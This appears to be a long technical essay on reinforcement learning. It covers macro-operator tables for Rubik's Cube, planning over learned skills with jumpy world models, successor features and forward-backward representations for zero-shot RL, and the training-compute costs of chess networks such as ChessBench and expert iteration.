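The figure of 4,096 is also correct only if the skills replace the single actions. If the agent keeps its four actions alongside the eight skills, all 10²⁴ sequences of single actions are still available, and a full search over 40 steps is slightly larger than it was without skills. The agent can limit itself to four choices from these twelve options, which gives 20,736 sequences, but any plan that includes a single action covers fewer than 40 steps.

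### Rubik's Cube from a table

In one well-understood case, skills remove the search completely. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) describes a program that solves Rubik's Cube by looking up fixed sequences of moves, called macros. It explains the method with the Eight Puzzle, a three-by-three frame that holds eight numbered tiles and one blank square. The player slides tiles into the blank until they are in order.

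The program places the blank first, then tile 1, tile 2 and so on. Its table has a column for each piece and a row for each position where that piece might be. Each entry is a macro that moves the piece from that position to its goal. The macro may disturb earlier pieces along the way, but it puts them back by the end. To solve a puzzle, the program finds the blank and runs the macro for its position, then does the same for each tile up to tile 6, without ever comparing alternatives. The last two tiles are then in the right places automatically.

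The table is small because each macro puts one piece in place. The blank can be in any of nine positions, tile 1 in any of the remaining eight, and so on down to three for tile 6. Multiplying these numbers gives the puzzle's 181,440 solvable arrangements. Adding them gives 42 cases, and in seven the piece is already in place, so the table needs only 35 macros.

Such a table exists whenever the effect of a move on a piece depends only on the positions of that piece and of the pieces before it in the order. Korf calls this property *serial decomposability*. In the Eight Puzzle, a tile can move only if the blank is next to it, so the blank has to come first. On Rubik's Cube, the effect of a twist on a small cube depends only on that cube's own position and orientation, so any order works.

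Korf's program learns the table by searching from the solved puzzle, trying shorter sequences of moves first. If a sequence leaves the first three pieces in place and moves the fourth to the bottom left corner, its reverse brings the fourth piece back from that corner. The program stores the reverse in the fourth column, in the row for that corner. A single search can fill the whole table this way.

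The Cube needs macros too long for a plain search to find, so the program looks for two short sequences that send the first few pieces to the same places. Running one sequence and then the other in reverse returns those pieces to where they started, usually with other pieces moved. The resulting macro can be up to twice as long as the search depth. This method filled all but seven of the 238 entries in the Cube's macro table, and the program built the last seven by joining existing macros. Learning the whole table took less than 15 minutes on a VAX computer of that period.

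Korf calculates that learning the table takes as long, up to constant factors, as solving one puzzle by ordinary search with the same subgoals. Every later puzzle then needs no search, so the table is a clear case of amortised optimization.

However, the solutions are much longer than they need to be. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* reports that the median shortest solution for a randomly scrambled Cube appears to be 18 moves. The program that found the shortest solutions still searched, but it reduced the search with large tables of the exact number of moves needed to solve parts of the Cube.

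| Puzzle | Arrangements | Macros | Average solution from the table | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 181,440 | 35 | 39.78 moves | 30 moves at most |
| 2×2×2 Cube | 3,674,160 | 75 | 27 moves | 8.76 moves on average |
| 3×3×3 Cube | about 4 × 10¹⁹ | 238 | 86.38 moves | about 18 moves (median) |

The table's solutions are still shorter than those of the ten people Korf asked, who needed 125 moves on average for the full Cube.

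The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows where the extra moves come from. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the shortest solution takes 7 moves. Korf's program places the smallest disk first (1 move), then the middle one (3 moves), then the largest (7 moves), 11 in total. Each macro is the shortest way to its own subgoal, but the program has to take apart the two-disk stack it has just built on the goal peg, which the shortest solution never builds there.

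A larger table can shorten the solutions. A table with the exact distance for each of the 2×2×2 Cube's 3.7 million arrangements would always give the shortest solution, as a chess tablebase gives the fastest win. *Towards Automated Discovery of God-Like Folk Algorithms for Rubik's Cube* (2022) describes a method for finding good compromises between the number of stored rules and the number of moves. Before any tuning, it solved every state of the 2×2×2 Cube with fewer than a tenth as many rules as states. That could still mean hundreds of thousands of rules, compared with Korf's 75.

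The table also works for only one goal. To reach a different arrangement, the program can use the table to find two solutions, one from the current state to the table's goal and one from the new arrangement to the table's goal. It then runs the first solution forward and the second in reverse. This needs no search, but it roughly doubles the number of moves.

### What each extra skill costs

Korf's program never has to choose between skills, because its table holds exactly one macro for each situation. Usually, though, several skills apply at once, and each new skill gives an agent more to consider. Artificial intelligence researchers ran into this in the 1980s and named it the *utility problem*. PRODIGY, a problem-solving program, learned rules for which branches of a search to follow or drop. It had to test its rules against the current state at each step, so each step took longer as the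 rules accumulated. Steven Minton found that the program could end up slower after learning than before. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that learned rules are worthwhile only if the total time saved by applying them exceeds the total time spent checking whether they apply.

The 40-step task shows how demanding this condition is. Doubling the library from 8 skills to 16 raises the number of four-decision sequences from 4,096 to 65,536. The number returns to 4,096 only if the new skills shorten the plan to three decisions. A greedy agent needed 32 evaluations with the original library and would need 48 for a three-decision plan with the larger one, so it gets back to 32 only if the plan shrinks to two decisions. A language-model agent that stores written procedures in a skill library faces the same trade-off, because it has to pick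 the right procedure from the whole library.

Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* that when an agent learns skills one after another, each new skill adds to the actions available for the next task, so standard methods without a world model need more and more samples. Their system, AgentOWL, learns a world model together with the skills and uses it to rule out unpromising skills before trying them.

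Given the current state and a skill, AgentOWL's model predicts only which of the agent's goals will hold when the skill ends. A language model writes short programs that each describe one regularity, and AgentOWL fits a weight for each program from a small amount of data. It starts with a strong assumption that a skill achieves its own goal and leaves the others unchanged, and drops this assumption only where the data contradict it.

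AgentOWL trains a policy inside this model and uses it to suggest skills in the real environment, where a second policy learns from the results. The agent always follows the suggestions at first and ignores them by the end of training. If no existing skill reaches a new goal, the language model picks a subgoal the agent can already achieve and that seems likely to help. AgentOWL then adds a new skill for getting from that subgoal to the new goal.

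Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on a simulated block-stacking task and on three Atari games with rare rewards, including Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored 0. AgentOWL mastered more skills than the methods they compared it with, and in Pitfall it was the only one to master some of the goals within 5 million steps. These results don't show that it would beat MuZero at full games, because the agent received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the image, and the researchers chose the goals by hand and put them in order of difficulty. They also counted a skill as mastered once it succeeded in half of its recent attempts.

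AgentOWL uses its world model during training to make learning more efficient as the number of choices grows. Once a skill is trained, a learned policy makes the choices without the world model.

### Planning over whole policies

The strongest recent evidence that search is still useful after skills are learned comes from robot tasks. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) added a planner that chooses which already trained policies to follow and in what order. Each policy takes a subgoal as input, so choosing a skill means choosing a subgoal.

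A *jumpy world model* predicts where the agent will be after following a given policy for many steps, without predicting the steps in between. The number of steps is random, with an average that the planner sets. Farebrother and colleagues trained one model for each type of policy on recorded data. Each model covers all subgoals and a range of jump lengths.

At each step, the planner works as follows:

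1. It uses the model to propose sequences of subgoals, 256 of them in the maze tasks and 1,024 in the tasks with cubes.
2. For each sequence, it chains the model's predictions, starting each jump where the previous one ended, and estimates the total reward from the predicted states.
3. It takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

With four cubes, each plan consists of four jumps of about 20 steps and a last one of about 80. A one-step model would have to make about 160 predictions in a row to look as far ahead, while the jumpy model makes five, so errors have far fewer chances to build up.

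Farebrother and colleagues tested five types of policy, each with and without the planner. Three of these (contrastive values, one-step values and Q-learning) learn goal-conditioned values from recordings. The other two are imitation methods and learn no values, as in the earlier robot experiments. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, first without the planner and then with it.

| Task | Contrastive values | One-step values | Q-learning | Plain imitation | Two-level imitation |
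|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 88 → 97 | 56 → 87 | 65 → 65 | 49 → 85 | 94 → 94 |
| Large maze | 84 → 90 | 21 → 61 | 23 → 48 | 18 → 73 | 78 → 92 |
| Giant maze | 16 → 29 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 42 → 79 |
| One cube | 28 → 86 | 37 → 66 | 58 → 91 | 90 → 99 | 80 → 97 |
| Two cubes | 2 → 50 | 10 → 57 | 12 → 82 | 15 → 97 | 76 → 77 |
| Three cubes | 1 → 73 | 1 → 67 | 12 → 83 | 9 → 92 | 64 → 83 |
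| Four cubes | 0 → 39 | 1 → 60 | 0 → 57 | 0 → 76 | 24 → 67 |

Plain imitation never succeeded with four cubes when it aimed directly at the final goal, but with the planner it became the best of the five policies. Farebrother and colleagues note that this policy generalizes poorly to distant goals. The planner gives it a sequence of nearby subgoals, which it apparently already handles well, consistent with the earlier finding that nearby goals are easier to aim for. In the giant maze, however, three of the five policies stayed at 3% or below even with the planner, so planning over skills doesn't make up for skills that are too weak.

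Each of the seven domains has five tasks, and the averages hide some losses. On one medium-maze task, the planner lowered the Q-learning policy's success rate from 90% to 53%. With the planner, no policy got above 20% on the fourth four-cube task, although four of the five reached at least 97% on the first. The figures for the policies alone are also imprecise. For two-level imitation with four cubes, the paper reports 24% in one table and 34% in another.

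To find the source of the gain, Farebrother and colleagues compared their planner with two simpler ones on the long tasks. The first planned over single actions, using a one-step model with the same kind of network. Planning over policies improved on its success rate by 201%, making it about three times as high. The second used the jumpy model to estimate the value of following each policy for the rest of the task, and picked the best one at every step. Planning over sequences of policies improved on it by 89%. Both figures are averages of relative gains, which can be large when the starting rates are low.

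The second comparison bears on whether skills remove the search. Picking the policy with the highest estimated value is a greedy choice among skills, and looking past the first skill nearly doubled the success rate on these tasks. However, the greedy planner was at a disadvantage because it judged each policy as if the agent would follow it until the end, whereas a true skill value accounts for good choices after the skill ends.

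Comparisons with HIQL and SHARSA, which do learn values that assume the agent acts well afterwards, gave a similar result. With two-level imitation, the planner reached 79% in the giant maze, compared with 65% for HIQL and 56% for SHARSA. With four cubes it reached 67%, while HIQL scored 0% and SHARSA 9%. In the medium maze, where one good policy is enough, HIQL scored 96% and the planner 94%. All the methods learned from the benchmark's standard recordings, which are far smaller than the billion-step datasets on which SHARSA did best, so better values learned from more data might close some of the gap.

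The planner does much more computation than a greedy agent. With its settings for four cubes, it evaluates 1,024 sequences of five jumps and draws 128 samples for each, or about 655,000 predicted states per decision. Each prediction takes 20 passes through the network.

Some of that computation was unnecessary when the skills were good. Planning every five steps instead of every step left two-level imitation almost unchanged, at 80% in the giant maze and 65% with four cubes, but the policy with contrastive values fell from 39% to 0% on four cubes. Removing the planner's search over the first single action had a similar effect. Two-level imitation did about as well as before, while the contrastive policy dropped from 73% to 5% on three cubes. Its movements were too random to rely on, so the planner had to choose them one at a time. With good skills, the planner therefore needs to search only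 over the order in which to use them.

The planner also needs good subgoal proposals. In the giant maze, with two-level imitation, it succeeded 79% of the time when the proposed subgoals led towards the goal, and 35% when they were places the robot might go next. With four cubes, it succeeded 9% of the time with goal-directed proposals and 67% with the others. Farebrother and colleagues chose the kind of proposal separately for mazes and cubes, so part of the planner's success comes from knowledge of the task.

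A planner can also choose subgoals that no skill can reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most agents that generate their own subgoals don't check whether they are reachable, and behave erratically when pursuing impossible ones. Zhao trained a separate network to identify and reject unreachable subgoals, which significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

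### When one skill undoes another

Korf's program solves Rubik's Cube without comparing any plans, whereas the robots with cubes did much better when they compared sequences. Both tasks involve putting many parts in place, but they differ in whether the agent can finish the parts in a fixed order without undoing earlier ones.

Korf calls a set of subgoals *serializable* if they can be reached in some order without undoing any already reached. Suppose a robot that can lift only one block at a time has to stack block A on block B and block B on block C. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B, but if it starts by putting B on C, it never has to undo anything. Given the right order, the robot needs no search, because it can always work on the first subgoal it hasn't reached.

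Rubik's Cube has no useful order for placing pieces one at a time with single twists, since placing another piece generally means moving the ones already in place. This also makes progress hard to measure. On the 2×2×2 Cube, Korf compared four natural scores, such as the number of pieces in their correct positions, with the true distance to the solution and found no useful relationship. Arrangements that looked nearly solved were, on average, further from the solution than a typical one, so a program that greedily increased such a score would make no progress toward solving the Cube.

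The macros solve this problem because each one restores any finished pieces it disturbs before it ends. The number of pieces finished in the fixed order therefore never falls from one macro to the next, which makes it a reliable guide for choosing macros, although it was useless for choosing twists. The right skills can thus let an agent complete goals in order without undoing earlier ones, even when single actions can't. AgentOWL's starting assumption, that a skill leaves the other goals as they were, amounts to a guess that the agent's skills already have this property.

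When the skills don't have it, the best skill to run now depends on the ones that come later, so the agent needs either a search over sequences or skill values that account for those later effects. Suppose a robot has to swap two cubes, and each of its skills puts one cube on its target. Neither skill can start, because the other cube is in the way. If the robot also has skills for setting each cube aside, it can solve the task in three steps: set one cube aside, place the other, then place the first. A robot that only counts finished cubes never takes the first step, because setting a cube aside finishes neither. A search through the 64 possible sequences of three skills finds the solution. A learned value can also favour setting a cube aside, provided training included swaps. A single skill that swaps two cubes would make both the search and the value unnecessary.

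## Acting on new goals without replanning

An ordinary value function applies to only one reward, which is why the junction robot kept turning right even when the reward on that side fell. Two learned methods let an agent act on a new goal without planning. The agent can store predictions of where its behaviour leads and calculate the value of that behaviour once it knows the reward, or it can use a value network that takes the goal as an input.

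### Storing visits instead of values

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed storing how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future. His *successor representation* is a table with the entries

M^π(s,s⁺) = expected discounted number of visits to s⁺, starting from s and following policy π

The value of s is then V^π(s) = Σ M^π(s,s⁺) r(s⁺), the sum over all states of the expected visits to each state times the reward there. The table M^π depends on the environment and the policy, and only r depends on the goal.

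Most tasks have too many states for such a table. In 2017 André Barreto and colleagues replaced the states with *features*, a short list of numbers φ that describes each step, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.) The *successor features* of a policy are the expected discounted sum of future features:

ψ^π(s,a) = expected value of [ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

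The action value is then Q^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a)·w. Successor features obey a Bellman equation with φ in place of the reward, so TD learning can estimate them (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). Their errors can therefore build up over long horizons, as errors in ordinary values do.

The robot at the junction needs only two features, one that counts left rewards and one that counts right rewards. Suppose it has learned the successor features of always turning right, with γ = 0.9.

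| Action now, then always right | Left payments | Right payments | Value if they pay 1 and 2 | Value if they pay 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0 | 4.74 | 9.47 | 2.37 |
| Turn left | 1 | 3.84 | 8.67 | 2.92 |

When the reward on the right falls, the robot changes one weight from 2 to 0.5, multiplies again and turns left. It needs no world model and no further training. If it isn't given the new weights, it can estimate them by regression from a few steps labelled with their new rewards.

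### Choosing among stored policies

An agent can store the successor features of several policies, each trained for a different reward. *Generalized policy improvement* is the rule for using them together. For a new w, the agent computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value found:

action = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψⁱ(s,a)·w

With exact successor features, the resulting behaviour is at least as good in every state as the best stored policy. The agent could match that policy by taking its action now and following it afterwards. The agent chooses a different action only if its predicted return is at least as high, and it can choose again at the next state.

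The result isn't guaranteed to be optimal. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with three doors. The left door gives ten coins and the right door gives ten gems, and either one ends the task. The middle door gives nothing and leads to a back room with three exits, which give eight coins, eight gems, and seven of each, respectively. The robot has stored two policies, one trained to collect coins and one trained to collect gems. Now a coin and a gem are each worth 1.

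If the robot starts in the back room, each stored policy would leave with 8, but the robot compares the exits and takes seven of each, for 14. From the hall it does worse, as these discounted totals of coins and gems show:

| Door | Coins and gems, coin policy | Coins and gems, gem policy | Highest stored value | True best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 10 | 10 |
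| Middle | 7.2, 0 | 0, 7.2 | 7.2 | 12.6 |

The robot takes a side door and earns 10, as both stored policies would. Its estimates for the middle door are based on what the stored policies would do in the back room, and neither would choose the mixed exit. Searching two steps ahead with a world model would find that exit, which earns 12.6.

The shortfall appears only when a gem is worth between about 0.59 and 1.70 coins, where the middle door is best. Outside that range, one of the stored policies is already optimal. A third policy, trained with equal weights, would be optimal throughout that range.

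Di Ventura and colleagues give a bound on the loss that extends earlier results. Its first term is 2/(1 − γ), times the largest feature vector's length, times the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights that a stored policy was trained on. Further terms cover rewards that the features can't express and errors in the learned ψ. In the hall the first term is 2/0.1 × 10 × 1 = 200, while the actual loss is 2.6, so the bound is as loose here as Singh and Yee's often is. The bound does suggest that storing more policies helps, but covering ten settings of each weight takes 100 policies for two features and 10⁵⁰ for fifty.

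### One network for many rewards

Diana Borsa and colleagues introduced *universal successor features*, which replace the collection of policies with a single network that takes the weights w as an extra input. During training, the network learns the successor features of the best policy for each of many sampled w. When a new reward arrives, the agent estimates w, feeds it to the network and acts greedily. In the hall, a network trained on weights close to (1, 1) would already have learned the middle route.

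Di Ventura and colleagues use this difference to ask what counts as acting without search. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* means acting on a new reward with no further training, planning or heavy computation. Universal successor features clearly qualify, because the amount of work doesn't grow with the number of behaviours the network has learned. Generalized policy improvement has to compare stored policies, so its work grows with their number. Di Ventura and colleagues argue that a method trained without any rewards must search its policies to guarantee optimal behaviour, and that a method can skip this search only if training has already matched policies to rewards. Universal successor features therefore do the search during training, which makes them a form of amortised optimization.

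Someone still has to choose the features. *Forward-backward representations*, developed by Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier, learn them together with the policies. They start from the *successor measure*, which extends Dayan's table to continuous states by recording the expected discounted time a policy spends in any region. Dividing by how common each state is in the recorded data gives a density, m(s,a,s⁺). Two networks approximate it:

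m(s,a,s⁺) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s⁺)

The vector B(s⁺) describes a state as a destination. F(s,a,z) describes where the agent goes if it takes action a in s and then follows policy z, where z is a vector of perhaps 50 numbers. The value of an action is the average, over recorded states, of the density times the reward. F doesn't depend on the destination, so it comes outside the average:

Q(s,a) = average of [ m(s,a,s⁺) r(s⁺) ] ≈ F(s,a,z) · average of [ B(s⁺) r(s⁺) ]

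The average on the right is the *task vector* for the reward r. Training makes each policy z act greedily on F(s,a,z)·z. If the agent sets z to the task vector, its policy is therefore greedy on its own action values for r, which is the Bellman equation's condition for optimal behaviour.

Suppose the agent has 10,000 recorded states, and the new reward is 1 in the 20 states near a charging station and 0 elsewhere. The agent computes the task vector by adding up the B vectors of those 20 states and dividing by 10,000. The vector is very short, but only its direction matters, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best behaviour. If the reward is at a single goal, the task vector points in the direction of B(goal).

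A task vector of fifty numbers can't distinguish every reward over a million states, although in theory the method can represent any reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that when several rewards share a task vector, the policy that does best on average is the optimal one for their mean. It also shows that the usual recipe, fitting the reward to the features and acting on the fit, is the best strategy on average if every state's reward is an independent random draw. Real tasks rarely meet this assumption, since neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards and many goals involve a single place.

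Di Ventura and colleagues compared these methods on a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, where they could calculate every error exactly. Successor features with a fixed set of policies had only a small learning error, but with many features their largest error came from lacking a policy for the new reward. Universal successor features had no such error but learned less accurately, because one network had to generalize across tasks. For forward-backward representations, the largest error came from compressing the density into two short vectors. The total errors were of similar size, so the methods differed mostly in the kind of error they made.

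### Giving the value network a goal

Many tasks only involve reaching some state, so a goal can replace the reward weights, as in HIQL's goal-conditioned value function. Tom Schaul and colleagues trained such networks in 2015, writing the action value for a goal g as Q(s,a,g). A new goal is then a new input, and what the network learned about one goal helps it estimate values for nearby goals.

Training such a network is difficult if the agent rarely reaches the goals it is given. *Hindsight experience replay*, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed in 2017, also trains the network on goals the agent reached by accident. Suppose a robot sets out for room 12 and ends up in room 7 after 30 steps. The learner stores the same steps a second time with room 7 as the goal and recalculates the rewards, which gives it an example of a successful trip. This is valid because the goal affects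 only the reward, not where each movement takes the robot. Any later state in the recording can serve as the goal for any earlier one, so 30 steps contain 465 pairs of a starting point and a goal that the robot reached from it. Q-learning can then join parts of different recordings into routes that the robot never took as a whole.

Ollivier argues that if every future task is to reach a goal, an agent should learn Q(s,g) directly in this way instead of using a general method for arbitrary rewards. But some tasks, such as running as fast as possible or getting to the kitchen without stepping on the carpet, can't be described as a state to reach. Functional reward encoding, a 2024 method that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, partly addresses this limitation. It uses a network to compress a sample of states and their rewards into a vector, and trains a value network that takes this vector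 as its input. The training rewards are a mixture of goals, weighted sums of state variables and random functions. However, if two quite different rewards produce nearly the same vector, the agent has to treat them alike.

### Rewards outside the features and thin data

A robot that counts only coins and gems can't represent a reward for leaving quietly. If noise is unrelated to either count, regression returns weights near zero and every door looks equally good. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the extreme case of a common problem, in which fitting a reward to learned features removes an important part of the task. A behavioural foundation model is a network trained without a particular task that can produce a policy for each task vector.

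Some objectives aren't sums of rewards. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) give an example with one state and two actions, where the aim is to use both actions equally often. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always chooses it, and if the rewards are equal, all policies are equally good, so no reward makes an even mixture the only best policy. They prove that an ordinary forward-backward model may therefore lack the right policy. Their version adds a bonus for randomness during training, so the model learns a range of random policies. It then searches the policy vectors for the one that best meets the new objective.

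Small datasets with little variety cause problems even when the features are adequate. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained forward-backward models to move a point through a maze. As the dataset became smaller and less varied, the models predicted higher values but still earned little reward. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward movement from the data and set two goals. The standard model overvalued the missing movements and reached neither goal, while a version trained to lower its estimates for actions absent from the data reached both. Other offline value learning methods also overestimate actions missing from the data, but in forward-backward models the error affects every task vector at once.

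The task vector can also cause errors. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) built an example with a ring-shaped region where most of the recorded states lie close to the inner edge. The rewards formed shapes such as a cross or two circles. The usual task vector is an average over the recorded states, so it mostly reflected the crowded inner part, and the shapes came out blurred. The model represented them much more sharply with a different vector.

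Training can also waste effort on tasks that teach the network little. Most methods draw their training vectors at random from all directions, but Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, note that the behaviours an agent can achieve usually differ in only a few of those directions. They prove that, for a random vector, the average variance in total reward between policies is the variance of the behaviours' feature totals divided by the number of features. If the variance of the feature totals stays the same, using 50 features instead of 5 cuts the variance in reward to a tenth, which makes it hard for the network to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Instead of drawing vectors at random, the researchers made each one by summing the discounted features along a recorded stretch of behaviour. This raised performance on new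 rewards by an average of 20% across several environments and methods.

### When the environment changes instead of the goal

Changing the weights can't correct successor features after the environment changes. Suppose someone locks the door to the junction robot's right-hand room. The robot still expects 4.74 right-hand rewards from turning right, and changing the value of those rewards doesn't correct that number. It has to relearn its predictions by trying the door, whereas a robot that searches can change one line of its world model. In a longer task, the correction spreads from the locked door to earlier states one backup at a time.

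Dependence on the old policy causes a similar fault even when the environment stays the same, as the middle door showed. Some researchers accept this fault for simplicity. Di Ventura and colleagues discuss a 2026 method that learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data, then acts greedily for each new reward. They report that it has performed well in practice, though it is not guaranteed to be optimal because its predictions assume that the agent returns to its old behaviour after one step.

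In *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Momennejad and colleagues used the two kinds of change to study how people make choices. Participants learned two chains of states. State 1 led to 3 and then to 5, which gave a large reward, and state 2 led to 4 and then to 6, which gave a small one. They then practised from states 3 and 4 only. In some of this practice, the rewards at 5 and 6 had swapped. In the rest, the rewards stayed the same but 3 now led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Either change made state 2 the better place to start, but the participants hadn't visited states 1 or 2 since the change.

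| How the learner chooses | After the rewards swap | After the links swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Still prefers 1 | Still prefers 1 |
| Successor representation | Switches to 2 | Still prefers 1 |
| Search with an updated model | Switches to 2 | Switches to 2 |

A learner with a successor representation still predicts that state 1 leads to 5, so it values state 1 correctly when the reward at 5 changes but incorrectly when the route changes. The participants adjusted their preferences more after the rewards swapped than after the links swapped, a difference that neither stored values nor full search would produce. But they adjusted somewhat to the new links, so a successor representation alone doesn't explain their choices either. A successor representation combined with some planning, or with mental replay of past experience, fits their choices better.

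An agent might also infer from recent events that its environment has changed. Jeen developed forward-backward models with a memory of past observations and actions, partly for environments whose dynamics the agent can't observe directly. The memory isn't of much use unless the model was trained on comparable changes.

### Better policies that the task vector misses

Sikchi and colleagues tested whether trained models can perform better than they do with their usual task vectors. They froze four behavioural foundation models and searched for a better task vector, z, starting from the usual one. This search is much smaller than retraining the policy, because z has hundreds of numbers and the policy network has millions. The 64 tasks included moving a point through a maze, controlling simulated walking robots, and 45 movements for a simulated humanoid.

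LoLA, one of two methods for adjusting the task vector, draws several vectors near the current one and runs each policy for 100 or 250 steps from the same starting state. It then shifts the vector towards those that produced more reward. ReLA, the other method, trains a small extra value network to account for the part of the reward that the features miss, and uses it to adjust the vector. The two methods improved performance by 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes. LoLA gained about 10% on the simpler robots and 40% on the humanoid in 20 episodes. Fine-tuning the whole policy network usually made performance drop first, and on the humanoid performance collapsed. The models therefore already contained better policies than the ones the usual task vector selected.

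To find the cause, the team ran a longer search over z. On recorded data, searching with the reward reconstructed from the features improved two of the models by about 10 to 15%, which suggests that training had not made each policy the best one for its own vector. Searching with the true reward worked better, so fitting the reward to the features had also lost important information.

LoLA tries out policies in the environment itself, so these gains are not evidence for lookahead with a world model. It also needs to return to chosen states, which is easy in a simulator and usually impossible for a physical robot. Because LoLA counts many real rewards before using a stored value, that value has a weight of only 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.006 after 250. The gains therefore came almost entirely from the stored policies rather than the stored values. Sikchi and colleagues also chose each model's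 settings by performance on the test tasks, which may make the gains look somewhat larger.

Asadulaev and colleagues carried out a similar search without new interaction. For each candidate vector, F and B predict which recorded states its policy would visit more often than they appear in the data. The method weights the recorded rewards accordingly to estimate the policy's total reward, then adjusts the vector to increase the estimate. On 16 control tasks, the average score rose from 592.5 to 627.2, about 6%, compared with 616.9 for LoLA. The paper reports 10%, the average of the percentage gains on each task. On eight longer robot tasks, average success rose only from 45% to 47%, entirely because of one puzzle on which it rose from 0 to 14%. The standard task vector did better on three of the other tasks.

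In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) searched these models for a large collection of policies that are all good but behave differently, so that a robot with a damaged leg, for example, could switch to a gait that avoids using it. Searching 50-number vectors consistently beat searching the weights of policy networks, which failed almost completely on tasks with rare rewards. Each run took 200,000 full episodes, or at least 100 million simulator steps, so this search needs far too much computation to repeat before every action.

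Di Ventura and colleagues place searches through stored policies between zero-shot action and planning, because these searches select among behaviours that a model has already learned, while a planner can construct new ones. In the hall, such a search can find the middle route only if training produced a policy that takes it. Neither Sikchi and colleagues nor Asadulaev and colleagues compared their methods with a planner that uses a world model, so their results don't show how much a planner would have helped on the same new rewards.

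## What learned values cost in training and in memory

A network that takes the reward as an input can act on a new goal immediately because it has already trained on many other goals. Chess and Go networks that play without search also get their strength from computation done during training. Learned values therefore largely move optimization from decision time to training. This doesn't settle how much computation they save overall, or whether a network of reasonable size can store the results.

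### The ChessBench bill

Ruoss and colleagues labeled the 15.3 billion moves in ChessBench by running Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each, which took 8,864 days of computing time, or about 24 years on one processor.

The same Stockfish time would be enough to choose about 510 million moves, since spending 50 milliseconds on each of about 30 legal moves takes 1.5 seconds. That amounts to some 13 million games in which Stockfish makes 40 moves each. Anyone who needed fewer games would have saved computation by running Stockfish directly, even before counting network training, which added 10 million steps of 4,096 examples each.

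The dataset contains about 530 million positions, and Stockfish spent about 1.5 seconds on each. Labelling therefore took as much computation as playing one searched move in every position. The network can save enough computation to make up for this only because it also plays well in positions outside the data.

In general, training in advance saves computation when the number of decisions exceeds

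training cost / (cost of searching for one decision − cost of one decision by the network)

where the search and the network play equally well. The ChessBench network is 412 rating points weaker than the search that labelled its data, so a fair comparison would use a shorter search. If Stockfish could match the network in a tenth of the time, the break-even point would rise from 13 million games to about 130 million. The network's own moves aren't free either. Monroe and colleagues estimate that it uses 427 billion arithmetic operations per move, assuming 20 legal moves.

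Another advantage of training in advance is that the work is easy to divide. A thousand processors could label ChessBench in nine days because no label depends on another. Searching for a single move is harder to divide. When Braun let a chess program follow 16 lines at once, each line started without the results of the others. With 100 searches per move, the program lost about 235 rating points. With 1,000, the estimated loss was 45 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

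### Search as the teacher

ChessBench could rely on an existing strong player. For a game without one, training has to produce the teacher as well. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced *expert iteration* for this purpose. The expert is a tree search, and the apprentice is a network that learns to copy it:

1. The apprentice plays games to produce a varied set of positions.
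2. The expert searches from each position, and its preferences among the moves become training targets.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to these targets.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves, and the cycle repeats.

The method alternates between search, which finds strong moves only for the current position, and training a network, which generalizes the results to similar positions. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this cycle as a version of policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy by acting greedily on its values, except that each improvement looks several steps ahead instead of one.

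Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides. They began with a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. A network trained on 400,000 of its moves won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. The labels took 4 billion simulations, not counting the games that supplied the positions. ChessBench used more than a thousand times as many searched moves, but the Hex board had only 81 cells and the tree search was much weaker than Stockfish.

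The network's move probabilities also improved the search, which then beat the plain search in 97% of games, although each simulation took twice as long. Plain search with twice as many simulations beat the original plain search in only 56% of games. Training computation can therefore be worthwhile even for a player that still searches at every move.

AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of expert iteration, and AlphaZero and Leela follow the same pattern. In a Leela training run from April 2024, the program examined 600 nodes of the search tree for each move of its training games. A player that uses the policy network directly makes one pass per move, so producing one training position takes hundreds of times as much computation as playing one move without search. Monroe and colleagues report that generating games takes by far the most computation in training. They needed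 comparatively little themselves because they trained their strongest network on games the Leela project had saved from that run.

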